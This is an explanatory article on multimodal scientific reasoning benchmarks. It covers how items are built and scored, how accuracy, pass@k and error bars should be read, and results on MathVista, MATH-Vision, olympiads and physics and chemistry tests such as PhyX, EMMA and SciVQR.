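# Scientific reasoning benchmarks for multimodal models: from mathematics and physics to olympiad and gaokao-style exams

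## What does a science question with a picture ask of a model?

Scientific reasoning benchmarks are sets of exam questions and exercises, many with a diagram, used to measure how well AI models solve problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and the other sciences. Many of these benchmarks test multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Can Significantly Advance Scientific Reasoning*, describe the usual design of these models. An encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector translates those lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model does not receive any visual detail that the encoder loses. It then writes its answer piece by piece, using the picture and the text together.

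A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the replies. An item is one question with its picture, scoring rule and reference answer. The reference answer is the one the benchmark treats as correct, and it is usually, but not always, correct. *SciVQR* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical recent collection. It has 3,254 items in six subjects, each with one image, taken from exams, textbooks and competitions between high school and graduate level.

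About 78 percent of the SciVQR items are multiple choice, which makes them easy to score, but guessing inflates the results. A model that can solve 60 percent of a set of four-option items and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 70 percent. The remaining SciVQR items are open-ended, so the model has to produce a number, a formula or a phrase, and blind guessing almost never works. For that reason, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote every multiple-choice question they had collected for *SeePhys*, a physics benchmark of 2,000 items, as an open-ended one.

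This makes the replies harder to score, since the scorer must decide whether 0.5 amperes matches 500 milliamperes, or 10.1 matches 10. Xiang and colleagues state how many significant figures they want and leave out questions with more than one defensible answer. A simple program checks the easy cases, and a second language model judges the rest.

### One circuit, four ways to get it wrong

Suppose the text of a question asks only for the current that the battery supplies in the circuit shown. The details are only in the drawing, where a 12-volt battery feeds a 4-ohm resistor. The wire then splits into two branches, each with a 4-ohm resistor, which rejoin before returning to the battery.

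The model first has to read the resistors' values and the battery's voltage from the picture, and see that two of the three resistors sit side by side. It then has to recall that current is voltage divided by resistance, that resistances in a row add up, and that for resistors side by side (in parallel) the reciprocals add up. Next it has to decide how these laws apply to the circuit and set up the equations. Finally, it has to calculate the current. For the parallel pair, 1/R = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so R is 2 ohms. The whole circuit has a resistance of 4 + 2 = 6 ohms, so the current is 12/6 = 2 amperes.

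A slip at any of these points can lead to the same wrong number.

| Where it fails | What the model does | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the picture | Misses the split and takes the resistors for a single chain | 12 / (4 + 4 + 4) = 1 ampere |
| Recalling the law | Sees the two branches, but adds parallel resistances, a rule that holds for capacitors | 12 / (4 + 8) = 1 ampere |
| Setting up the equations | Knows the rules, but writes one equation with the same current in all three resistors | 12 = 4I + 4I + 4I, so I = 1 ampere |
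| Calculating | Has the right equations, but adds 1/4 and 1/4 to get 1/8, hence 8 ohms for the pair | 12 / (4 + 8) = 1 ampere |

The scorer compares 1 ampere with the reference answer of 2 amperes and marks the item wrong, whichever mistake produced it. An accuracy figure counts these verdicts without showing what caused the errors. It can also hide errors. A model that reads the battery the wrong way round will still answer 2 amperes if the question asks only for the size of the current. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that final-answer accuracy does not distinguish perceiving a diagram from reasoning about it, and that models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty steps.

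Real circuit problems show the same mixture. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of that year, 83 problems from an undergraduate course at Georgia Tech. It solved 66, or 79.5 percent. The researchers then went through the 17 failures by hand. In six the model had misread the polarity of a voltage or current source. In five it had the direction of a current wrong, in two it had misread which elements connect to which, and in five the analysis itself was faulty. (One problem counts twice.)

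The cause of an error matters because different causes need different repairs. When Chen and colleagues cropped the drawing to show one source at a time, the model read the polarity reliably. Cropping did not fix faulty analysis, which they caught by running the circuit through a simulator and comparing answers. With both repairs, and a human intervening where mismatches persisted, the system solved 81 of the 83 problems.

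These kinds of error overlap more than the table suggests. The paper's abstract classifies the five current-direction failures as reasoning errors, yet the remedy was a prompt that made the model describe the arrows in the drawing more carefully. Researchers also classify errors differently, so percentages from one scheme do not apply to another. Jaiswal and colleagues divide reasoning errors into misunderstanding the problem, applying the wrong concept and miscalculating. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark on which models must diagnose other solutions, has a category for wrong laws and formulas but puts slips of logic in a general category of reasoning error.

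*PhysicsArena* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead grades the stages separately from the start. It asks models to list the physical ingredients of a problem, describe the process, and then solve it. Among the ingredients, models did worst on the objects present and the connections between them, and the circuit problem above depends on reading connections correctly. GPT-4o gave the best descriptions of the process but completed only 20.7 percent of the solutions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better at reading objects, geometry and fields, completed 24.0 percent. These results are suggestive at best, because GPT-4o also drafted the annotations and graded the replies, which may have inflated the scores for its own descriptions.

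Those models are now old, but current models still misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, a little over half of them with images. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73 percent of them to visual perception. That figure is a poor guide to how often models get physics questions wrong for the same reason, because the test questions are not about science and the starting questions were chosen from ones that some model had already got wrong. The results do show that a model can be strong at mathematics and still miscount the objects in a photograph.

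In a physics problem, such a misreading usually causes further errors, and a longer solution leaves room for more of them. Yan and colleagues give the example of a force diagram, where misreading one arrow makes the net force wrong, along with every later step that uses it.

### School exam, university course, olympiad

Benchmark builders take their questions from three educational levels. At the school level, the best-known source is the gaokao, China's national college entrance examination, and the 5,103 illustrated problems in PhysicsArena are of roughly that standard. School questions tend to be short and need only a few steps. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, the average question has 12 words in ScienceQA, a school-level collection, and 59 in the college-level MMMU. The picture typically shows the whole situation, such as a block on a slope or a simple circuit. When the questions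 come from a real examination, the natural human baseline is the marks of the students who took it.

University items come from textbooks, problem sets and course exams. They assume more theory and more specialised notation, and a solution may require solving a differential equation before calculating any numbers. Someone who has not taken the course may be unable to read the diagrams. Model scores are also harder to compare with human performance, because no known population sits textbook exercises under exam conditions. Anyone who wants a comparison has to recruit people and test them.

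A science olympiad is a competition for secondary school students, with long problems and an official marking scheme. The international ones are the IPhO for physics, the IChO for chemistry and the IBO for biology. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 360 problems from 13 physics competition papers of 2024 and 2025. Many problems start with a long description followed by linked subquestions, so part (c) may need the result of part (a). Formulas are the most common type of answer (45 percent), while numbers make up 27 percent.

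Olympiads also provide the most precise human reference point, the medal threshold, which is the lowest human score that earned a given medal in a given year. For the 2025 IPhO, Yu and colleagues put gold at 19.7 points out of 30, silver at 12.1 and bronze at 7.2, while the best contestant scored 29.2. These thresholds cover only the theory exam. Contestants also take an experimental exam, which the HiPhO benchmark leaves out, so a model that "wins gold" on HiPhO has reached the gold threshold only on theory.

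The figure's role varies considerably even within one olympiad exam. Yu and colleagues distinguish problems with no figure from those where the figure merely illustrates the text, defines variables or positions, or holds data that the text omits, such as a curve from which the solver must read values. Xiang and colleagues draw a coarser distinction, calling a problem vision-essential if the figure contains information needed to solve it, as the circuit above does, and vision-optional if the text is enough. Three quarters of the problems in SeePhys are vision-essential.

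A question's tier shows where it comes from and is only a rough guide to how hard a model will find it. On SeePhys, which runs from middle school to PhD qualifying exams, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6 percent on the middle-school items and 53.8 percent on the master's items, but 46.7 percent on advanced olympiad problems. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the same period, the advanced olympiad problems were the hardest of the eight levels (41.8 percent), and it scored 53.4 percent on the PhD exams. A likely reason is that PhD exams demand knowledge, which models have plenty of, while olympiad problems require long chains of reasoning from fairly elementary physics.

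### Reading a score

Accuracy, also called the answer score, is the share of items whose final answer the scorer judges correct. It doesn't include the working, which some benchmarks score separately.

Models usually answer with a degree of randomness, so the same model may solve an item at one attempt and fail it at the next. Researchers therefore often run each item several times, and there are two common ways to report the result. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts. *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes it as the accuracy to expect from a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of items that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Run each item n times, where n is at least k, and count the c correct answers. Then, for that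 item,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items.

If a model attempts an item six times and gets it right twice, its average accuracy on that item is 33 percent, but its pass@4 from the same six answers is 93 percent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts, and only one of them contains no correct answer, so pass@4 is 14/15.

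The gap is smaller over a whole benchmark but still large enough to mislead. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller current models, had an average accuracy of 74.8 percent and a pass@4 of 85.4 percent. Its pass^4, the probability that four attempts were all correct, was 60.9 percent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in the test, the three figures were 97.8, 97.9 and 97.5 percent.

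Pass@k is the more generous measure because it assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. This is often reasonable in programming, where one can run the code to check it. In the 2021 paper, one model produced at least one working program in 100 tries for 77.5 percent of the problems, but when the program with the highest probability under the model was chosen, the figure dropped to 44.5 percent. Mean@k is fairer for comparisons with people because an exam candidate hands in only one set of answers.

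Even a fair number is uncertain, because another set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for items marked right or wrong is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

with p the accuracy and n now the number of items. At 80 percent accuracy the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 items and about 1.3 for 1,000. Roughly two standard errors on either side make a 95 percent interval, so 80 percent on 100 items means somewhere between 72 and 88. For the 83 circuit problems the interval runs from about 71 to 88. Two models that score 80 and 85 on separate sets of 100 such items may well be equally good.

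Repeated attempts reduce the standard error only up to a point, because the choice of questions remains a source of chance. In an example that Miller works through, four attempts per item halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but subquestions about the same apparatus are not. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. HiPhO's 519 subquestions therefore give less information than 519 independent items would. *PhysElite* (2026) makes the related objection that HiPhO's 360 problems are too few for statistics by level of difficulty.

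For small benchmarks, the standard error formula understates uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results and found that with 100 items, the formula's 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula breaks down altogether at the extremes, giving a standard error of zero to a model that gets 20 out of 20 right. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives a more believable range of 84 to 100 percent. This matters especially for olympiad papers, which have only a few long problems.

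As a benchmark ages, it can become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. It can also become contaminated, meaning that its items, or close variants of them, were in a model's training data, so a correct answer may come partly from memory.

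## How did mathematics tests come to include pictures?

The first reasoning benchmarks to become standard for language models tested mathematics using only text. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 elementary-school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. The solver halves 48 to get 24, then adds 24 to 48 to get 72. Each problem takes two to eight such steps and needs only basic arithmetic.

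MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the same year, is harder. Its 12,500 problems come from high school competitions. In one, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two marbles he can choose. There is one group with two yellow marbles and there are six with two different colours, so the answer is 7. The difficulty lies in splitting the problem into the right cases, since the arithmetic is trivial.

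Mathematics was the natural first subject because its problems often have a single short answer. A program can check thousands of such answers with almost no effort, and nobody has to decide how much credit a reply deserves. By contrast, a question about why a reaction slows down in the cold needs a marker who knows some chemistry. Competitions and textbooks had also published many thousands of problems with answers, most of which could be stated fully in a few lines of text. Because they relied on short answers, neither benchmark asked for proofs, where a grader has to judge the argument itself.

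Within a few years, both tests became too easy to separate the leading models. The best system of 2021 solved about 55 percent of GSM8K. GPT-4 reached 92.0 percent in 2023, and *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) already described the benchmark as saturated. On MATH, the best model initially scored 6.9 percent, while a computer science doctoral student scored about 40 percent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3 percent on a subset of 500 MATH problems.

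### Geometry diagrams

MATH included some diagrams, but they were written as drawing code, so a text-only model could read a triangle as a list of coordinates and commands.

Two datasets from 2021 used actual images. Geometry3K, by Pan Lu and colleagues, has 3,002 problems from school textbooks, and GeoQA, by Jiaqi Chen and colleagues, has about 5,000 from Chinese middle-school exams. Both are multiple choice with four options. A typical problem shows a triangle or circle with a few lengths and angles marked, and the solver has to find a missing one.

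The solver that Lu and colleagues built for Geometry3K first translated the text and diagram into formal statements, such as that two lines are perpendicular, and then applied theorems to find the unknown value. It answered 57.5 percent of the problems correctly. When the researchers gave it correct formal statements instead, the score rose to 78.3 percent, so errors in translation had lowered its score by about 21 points. Human experts scored 90.9 percent. On GeoQA, the first solver scored about 60 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people.

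Since 2023 these collections have mattered mostly as parts of larger ones. MathVista includes Geometry3K and GeoQA+, an extended version of GeoQA, among its sources. On its geometry problems GPT-4V, OpenAI's first model to take images, scored 50.5 percent in 2023, and the human annotators scored 48.4 percent. That human score is far below the 90.9 percent on Geometry3K largely because of who took the test. Lu and colleagues recruited people with at least a high school diploma through an online marketplace and gave them 20 minutes for five questions. Models are therefore being compared with hurried adults who may not have done any geometry for years.

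The same results cast doubt on how much the diagrams mattered. GPT-4 received only the text of the questions and still got 44.7 percent of the geometry problems right, so much of the information was evidently in the wording and the answer options. *MathVerse* (2024) later examined this weakness with 2,612 problems, each in several versions.

### MathVista and MATH-Vision

MathVista was an attempt to go beyond geometry by combining 28 existing datasets with three new ones, for a total of 6,141 items. Nine of the existing datasets were mathematical. The other 19 consisted of general questions about images, from which Lu and colleagues used a simple rule to select those that had a numerical answer or contained a quantity word. Three annotators then removed the questions that involved no mathematical reasoning, which cut 4,949 candidates to 2,739. The new datasets, with 736 items in all, cover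 puzzle figures, plots of functions, and charts and tables from scientific papers.

The result is a broad test, with bar charts, maps, photographs and food chains as well as triangles. Many questions require reading a value from a figure and doing something simple with it. About 55 percent of the items are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a list. At release, GPT-4V came first with 49.9 percent, about 15 points ahead of Google's Bard.

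Bard's score also overstated how well it reasoned. Human reviewers checked 250 of its answers and found that about 15 percent were correct but had a partly or wholly wrong explanation. In one case, Bard used the law of cosines to find the right length because it had not noticed that the triangle was isosceles.

By early 2024 the best models scored close to the human average on MathVista. In *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that, because of the questions MathVista used, this didn't mean the models reasoned about pictures as well as an average person. In the final version of the paper, they count 310 MathVista items that ask for the age gap between people in a photograph, which depends mainly on recognising who they are. Another 150 involve moving a ruler to measure something, and 352 are biology questions. People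 had often written these questions after being given an image and told to ask something about it, and they tended to ask the same few things.

MATH-Vision takes both its questions and their pictures from real competitions. Its 3,040 problems come from 19 contests for pupils from elementary to high school. Almost half are from Math Kangaroo, a contest with many visual puzzles, and a quarter are from the American AMC and AIME. Wang and colleagues started with about 9,000 problems, kept the roughly 3,500 that had images, and then removed duplicates and faulty problems. To reduce contamination, they preferred contests that publish the answers in a separate document. Half of the problems are multiple choice with five options, and the rest are open-ended.

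| | MathVista | MATH-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a question | 15.6 words | 42.3 words |
| Random guessing | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4, text of the question only | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4V, at the benchmark's release | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 63.8% | 30.4% |
| Human average | 60.3% | 68.8% |

(The MathVista scores are for a subset of 1,000 items, which most researchers use because the answers to the rest are not public.)

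GPT-4o scored slightly above the human average on MathVista and less than half the human average on MATH-Vision. Guessing explains very little of the difference between its two scores. If GPT-4o guessed at random on problems it couldn't solve, it solved about 56 percent of MathVista and 25 percent of MATH-Vision, which still leaves a gap of 31 points.

One MathVista item shows a table of the laps that a racing driver completed on five days (53, 53, 53, 55 and 55), and the task is to find the mode, the number that occurs most often. This is easy once the five numbers are known. GPT-4 solved the item without seeing the image. Lu and colleagues extracted the table's text with text-recognition software and gave it to GPT-4, which wrote a short program that returned 53.

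One MATH-Vision item, from a test for elementary school pupils, shows a brick wall with a hole in it and asks how many bricks are missing. The answer is 6. GPT-4o answered 8, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which led on MathVista at the time, answered 9. The wall has no text to recognize, so the solver has to continue the brick pattern across the gap and count bricks that are not in the picture. MathVista images often contain data, and a model that can extract the data is left with a problem like those in GSM8K. MATH-Vision problems frequently require reasoning about shapes and positions.

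Familiarity may also have widened the gap. Many of MathVista's source datasets came with training sets of similar questions, which developers could have used, whereas Wang and colleagues believed that most of their problems were new to the models. There is also some evidence that long reasoning helps less on MathVista than on harder tests. Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared two variants of the open model Qwen3-VL on *OMIBench*, their set of olympiad problems with several images each. The variant trained to reason at length before answering did about 10 percent better than the other, and they put the gain on MathVista at under 5 percent.

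### Where the two picture tests stand now

Scores on both tests have since passed the human averages. The highest MathVista score on Wizwand's *Math & Reasoning on MathVista mini*, which collects published results, is 82.9 percent, for Qwen3.5-Omni in April 2026. The next two scores are 82.8 and 82.3 percent, differences too small to be meaningful on a test of 1,000 items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI*, a database of 263 models' answers to each item, still lists the benchmark as unsaturated. A score of 83 percent leaves some room for improvement, but it is hard to say how much, because the highest score a careful solver could reach can't be inferred from the human average of 60.3 percent.

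The official leaderboard for MATH-Vision, the benchmark from *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 73.3 percent and GPT-5 second with 72.0 percent. Its newest entries date from August 2025, so it doesn't cover current models. Even for 2025, "above the human average" is a misleading summary, because models and people fail at different things. The highest-ranked model with a score for each subject is Step R1-V-Mini, from the Chinese company StepFun, with 56.6 percent overall.

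| Subject | Human average | Step R1-V-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 33.5% | 66.5% |
| Areas | 47.2% | 65.8% |
| Algebra | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| Solid geometry | 87.3% | 53.3% |
| Counting | 98.5% | 28.4% |
| Topology | 99.8% | 30.4% |

People get nearly all the counting and topology problems right (one topology problem is to find the order in which a pencil moving along a tangled line passes three shapes), but they often fail at angle problems because they have forgotten the theorems they need. The model does better on angles than on counting or topology. Topology has only about two dozen problems, so the exact score there means little, but the pattern also holds for counting.

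The overall comparison therefore depends on the mix of subjects. MATH-Vision has a smaller version of 304 items, 19 from each of its 16 subjects, which gives the visual puzzles more weight than in the full set. People averaged 75.7 percent on that version in the first paper by Wang and colleagues. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8 percent on it, according to *MathVision bucket*, a dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was thus four to five points ahead of people on the full benchmark but 12 points behind them on the balanced subset. Anyone claiming that a model has overtaken people on visual mathematics needs to specify which version they used.

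The same page gives results for photographs of the problems instead of clean digital images. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 63.8 to 49.0 percent, although the mathematics was unchanged. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.5 to 35.5 percent, and of the nine configurations listed, only o4-mini improved, by a little over one point. With 304 items, chance could easily explain o4-mini's gain but not Gemini's 15-point fall. Models of that generation were evidently sensitive to image quality, and a benchmark with clean scans does not measure this sensitivity.

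### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Wang and colleagues left the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) out of MATH-Vision because it was too difficult for the models of the time and rarely uses pictures. The IMO did not remain too difficult for models for long.

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants have to write proofs, which no answer-matching program can check. At the 2024 olympiad Google's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but they needed two to three days of computation. Himalaya Times (2025) reported that a year later Google's Gemini model worked within the contestants' limit of 4.5 hours a session. It scored 35 points, a gold-medal result, and the IMO's president said that the graders had found its solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI also reached 35 points with an experimental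 model, whose proofs three former medallists graded independently. Dawn (2025) reported that about 10 percent of the human contestants won gold that year and five had perfect scores.

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems for a perfect 42 points (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). It was the smallest model in its family. Huawei also got a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. An investor at Menlo Ventures then gave the same problems to four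 more AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

These results are strong evidence of mathematical reasoning, partly because the problems are new each year. (MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, relies on the same advantage.)

IMO problems are almost entirely text, so a model with no image input could earn all 42 points. IMO scores are therefore not evidence that a model can read a picture. Even a geometry problem describes its circles and lines in words, names the points where they meet and asks for a proof. Contestants draw the figure themselves if they want one.

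A perfect score also doesn't show that a model can draw the figure. *MathVis* (2026), a benchmark of 512 questions published in October, has models produce mathematical figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 31 percent of the questions on its first attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 27 percent. With three attempts per question, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one acceptable figure for 38 percent.

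## How were physics, chemistry and the other sciences added?

The first science tests with diagrams are older than the geometry datasets of 2021. In 2016, Aniruddha Kembhavi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI published AI2D, a collection of elementary-school science diagrams with questions about them. Typical subjects are food webs, life cycles and the phases of the moon. To use a food web, a solver has to know that its arrows run from the eaten to the eater. TQA, which came out a year later, included the middle-school lesson for each set of questions so the solver could look things up, but the first systems still did little better than guessing on the questions with diagrams.

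Pan Lu and colleagues followed in 2022 with ScienceQA, which covers first grade through the end of high school and includes some social science and language questions. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could not take images, scored 75 percent with captions in place of the pictures, against 88 percent for people. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, report that a model called CogVLM reached 92 percent on the questions with pictures a year later, and that most ScienceQA questions are at elementary or middle-school level. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?*, cite a finding that text alone is enough to answer about 90 percent of ScienceQA's physics and chemistry questions.

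| | Year | Level | Items | Answer format | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 2016 | elementary school | about 15,000 on 5,000 diagrams | multiple choice | 38% |
| TQA | 2017 | middle school | 26,260, almost half with a diagram | multiple choice, true or false | near guessing on diagram questions |
| ScienceQA | 2022 | school, all grades | 21,208, almost half with a picture | multiple choice | 75% |
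| SciBench | 2023 | university | about 700 | a number | 36% |
| MMMU | 2023 | university | 11,550, nearly all with a picture | 94% multiple choice | 56% |

SciBench, by Xiaoxuan Wang and colleagues, took its problems from university textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The problems were harder than those in earlier benchmarks but had fewer images, since the first version was essentially text. In *PhyX*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) count only 64 physics questions with images even in a later version of SciBench.

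MMMU combined university-level questions with pictures. About 50 students collected the questions from textbooks, lecture materials and online sources, and the researchers removed the easiest tenth. MMMU is only partly a science test, because its 30 subjects include music, art history and accounting. Of the 10,500 questions in the main test set, 2,426 are in science, 2,784 in technology and engineering, and 1,752 in health and medicine. An overall score can therefore hide large differences between fields. VILA1.5, an open model that Yue and colleagues tested, scored 74.0 percent in the humanities and social sciences but 37.7 percent in science.

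The pictures were also new. The project's website, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*, lists 3,184 diagrams, 2,267 tables and 573 chemical structures. All the models compared there did very badly on the chemical structures, and some scored close to chance.

MMMU and AI2D no longer distinguish the best models. Anthropic reported 94.7 percent on AI2D for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus has the highest MMMU score, 86.0 percent, in LLM Stats' *MMMU*, a page that collects published results. Human scores on MMMU, from 90 final-year students (three per subject) who could consult their textbooks, ranged from 76.2 percent for the weakest to 88.6 percent for the strongest. On MMMU-Pro, a stricter version of the test, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) reports 90.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, with ten other models within 2.5 points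 of it. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark. Future MMMU scores will be harder to interpret because the project published the test set's answers in February 2026, according to its code page, *MMMU Benchmark*, and newer models may have trained on them.

### What science adds to mathematics

Unlike a mathematics problem, which usually states everything that matters, a physics problem describes a situation in the world, and the solver has to decide which details to ignore.

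One PhyX question concerns a light cable wound around a solid 50-kilogram cylinder, which turns without friction about a fixed axis. Someone pulls the cable with a force of 9 newtons over 2 metres, and the task is to find the cable's final speed. "Light" means that the cable's mass is treated as zero, so all the work, 9 × 2 = 18 joules, goes into spinning the cylinder. The energy of a spinning solid cylinder is mv²/4, where m is its mass and v is the speed of its surface, which is also the speed of the cable. This gives 18 = 12.5v², so v = 1.2 metres per second.

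GPT-4o used all these formulas, but it also added a kinetic energy term for the cable, mv²/2, and calculated it with the cylinder's mass of 50 kilograms. The algebra was correct, but the wrong mass led to 18 = 37.5v² and an answer of 0.69 metres per second.

Scientific answers also have units and limited precision, and benchmarks differ in how close an answer must be. SciBench specifies the unit in the question and accepts answers within 5 percent. PhyX uses a language model as its grader and instructs it to accept 46,300 newtons for 46.3 kilonewtons and 36.1 kilograms for 36.00, but to reject 11.3 metres per second for 12. On SciVQR, Guo and colleagues tell their grader to write numbers above 1 in scientific notation and allow a difference of 0.1. An answer of 1,100 therefore passes when the reference answer is 1,000, an error of 10 percent, but the permitted error is about 1 percent when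 the reference is 9,000.

Each science has its own conventions for drawings. The length of a wire in a circuit diagram usually has no meaning, whereas the angles in a ray diagram are often essential. In the usual drawing of an organic molecule, every unlabelled corner is a carbon atom, and most of the hydrogen atoms are left out. Interpreting a spectrum requires both reading the positions of its peaks and knowing which chemical groups produce them.

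One SciVQR question requires both reading a picture and knowing a convention, because the model must work out a mineral's formula from a picture of its unit cell, the block that repeats throughout the crystal. An atom on a face of the block belongs to two neighbouring blocks and counts as a half, while an atom inside counts in full. GPT-4o had the counting rule right but placed the copper atoms on the faces instead of inside. It arrived at Cu₃O, which was not among the options, instead of the correct answer, Cu₂O.

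Finally, some scientific facts, such as the melting point of tin, can't be worked out by reasoning alone. A solver must either know them or find them in the question.

### EMMA, PhyX and SciVQR

Three newer benchmarks try to test these abilities together, and each has a different rule for choosing questions.

Hao and colleagues built EMMA from questions that should not be solvable from a good description of the picture alone. They had GPT-4o write a caption for each picture in several older benchmarks. Three models then each tried every question ten times, with the caption in place of the picture. If any model was right at least five times, the researchers discarded the question. One discarded question, from MathVista, asked whether a plotted function is even or odd. The picture contained the formula, so the caption did too.

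Only 80 physics and 20 chemistry questions from the older collections passed the filter. Hao and colleagues added more of their own, for a total of 2,788 questions: 892 in mathematics, 156 in physics, 1,176 in chemistry and 564 on code for charts. Most of the chemistry questions are about molecules, for example counting bonds or following arrows that show how electrons move in a reaction.

One of the physics items requires finding the direction of the net electric force on a charge. A person would draw an arrow for each force and add the arrows. GPT-4o correctly stated that like charges repel, but then gave the wrong direction for the repulsive force.

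On a balanced subset of 400 questions, OpenAI's o1 scored highest among the models, at 45.75 percent, while human experts averaged 77.75 percent and guessing would have scored 22.75 percent. The gap was much smaller in physics, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 57 percent and the experts 64.5 percent. In chemistry, the best model scored 44 percent and the experts 86 percent. These results date from January 2025, and the models have long been superseded.

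Two features of EMMA distort its scores, one downward and one upward. GPT-4o wrote the captions and was one of the three models in the filter, so part of the benchmark consists of questions it had already failed under those conditions. A poor caption could also have kept an easy question in. In the other direction, Hao and colleagues report a pass@16 of 81.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and treat such figures as upper bounds on what extra attempts can achieve. But pass@16 is a weak measure of reasoning when most questions are multiple choice, because sixteen blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer about 99 percent of the time.

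PhyX has 3,000 questions in mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, waves and acoustics, optics, and modern physics, at roughly university level. Its construction rule concerns overlap. Shen and colleagues wrote each question in three versions: the original text, a text without the information that the picture repeats, and the bare question. Every version exists both as multiple choice and as an open-ended question. They also labelled the questions with six types of reasoning:

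- physical model grounding: recognising which laws and which simplified picture of the situation apply
- spatial relations: working with positions, angles and directions
- multi-formula reasoning: combining several laws, often by feeding the result of one into another
- implicit conditions: using what the wording implies, as when "starts from rest" means an initial speed of zero
- numerical reasoning: using advanced mathematics, such as calculus or differential equations
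- prediction: working out what a system will do next

A question can have more than one label. The cable question is labeled as both model grounding and multi-formula reasoning, although GPT-4o got it wrong because of an implicit condition, the word "light". The labels are best taken as a rough description of what the benchmark covers.

The main results are for 1,000 open-ended questions without the repeated information. In May 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score among the multimodal models, at 45.8 percent, and GPT-4o scored 32.5 percent. Three groups of five physics students scored between 75.6 and 78.9 percent. Each student answered only 18 questions, so chance could easily explain the differences between the groups, but not their lead over the models.

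The highest model score, 51.2 percent, came from DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images and worked from captions written by GPT-4o. It outscored multimodal models that saw the images but reasoned less well.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that physics is harder for models than mathematics, but their evidence does not support this. They compare GPT-4o's 32.5 percent on PhyX with scores of 63.8 percent on both MathVista and MATH-Vision. The MathVista figure is right, but Wang and colleagues report 30.4 percent for GPT-4o on MATH-Vision, slightly below its PhyX score.

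Guo and colleagues designed SciVQR to cover a broad range of subjects. Its 54 subfields range from optics and organic chemistry to cosmology, botany and population geography. More than 20 postgraduates went through 15 competitions, nine college entrance exams and six university exams and textbooks, and kept questions that seemed to require the picture. Expert solutions accompany 46 percent of the questions.

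In one item, a ball hangs from two massless ropes. Rope A runs up to the ceiling at an angle θ from the vertical, and rope B runs horizontally to the wall. Someone cuts B. The answer is the tension in A immediately after the cut, divided by the tension before it.

Before the cut, the vertical part of the tension balances the weight, so T cos θ = mg and T = mg/cos θ. After the cut, the ball begins to swing along an arc, so it accelerates at right angles to the rope. It has no speed at that instant, so the forces along the rope still balance. This makes the tension mg cos θ and the ratio cos²θ. GPT-4o assumed that the vertical forces still balanced, so it got a tension of mg and a ratio of cos θ, one of the wrong options.

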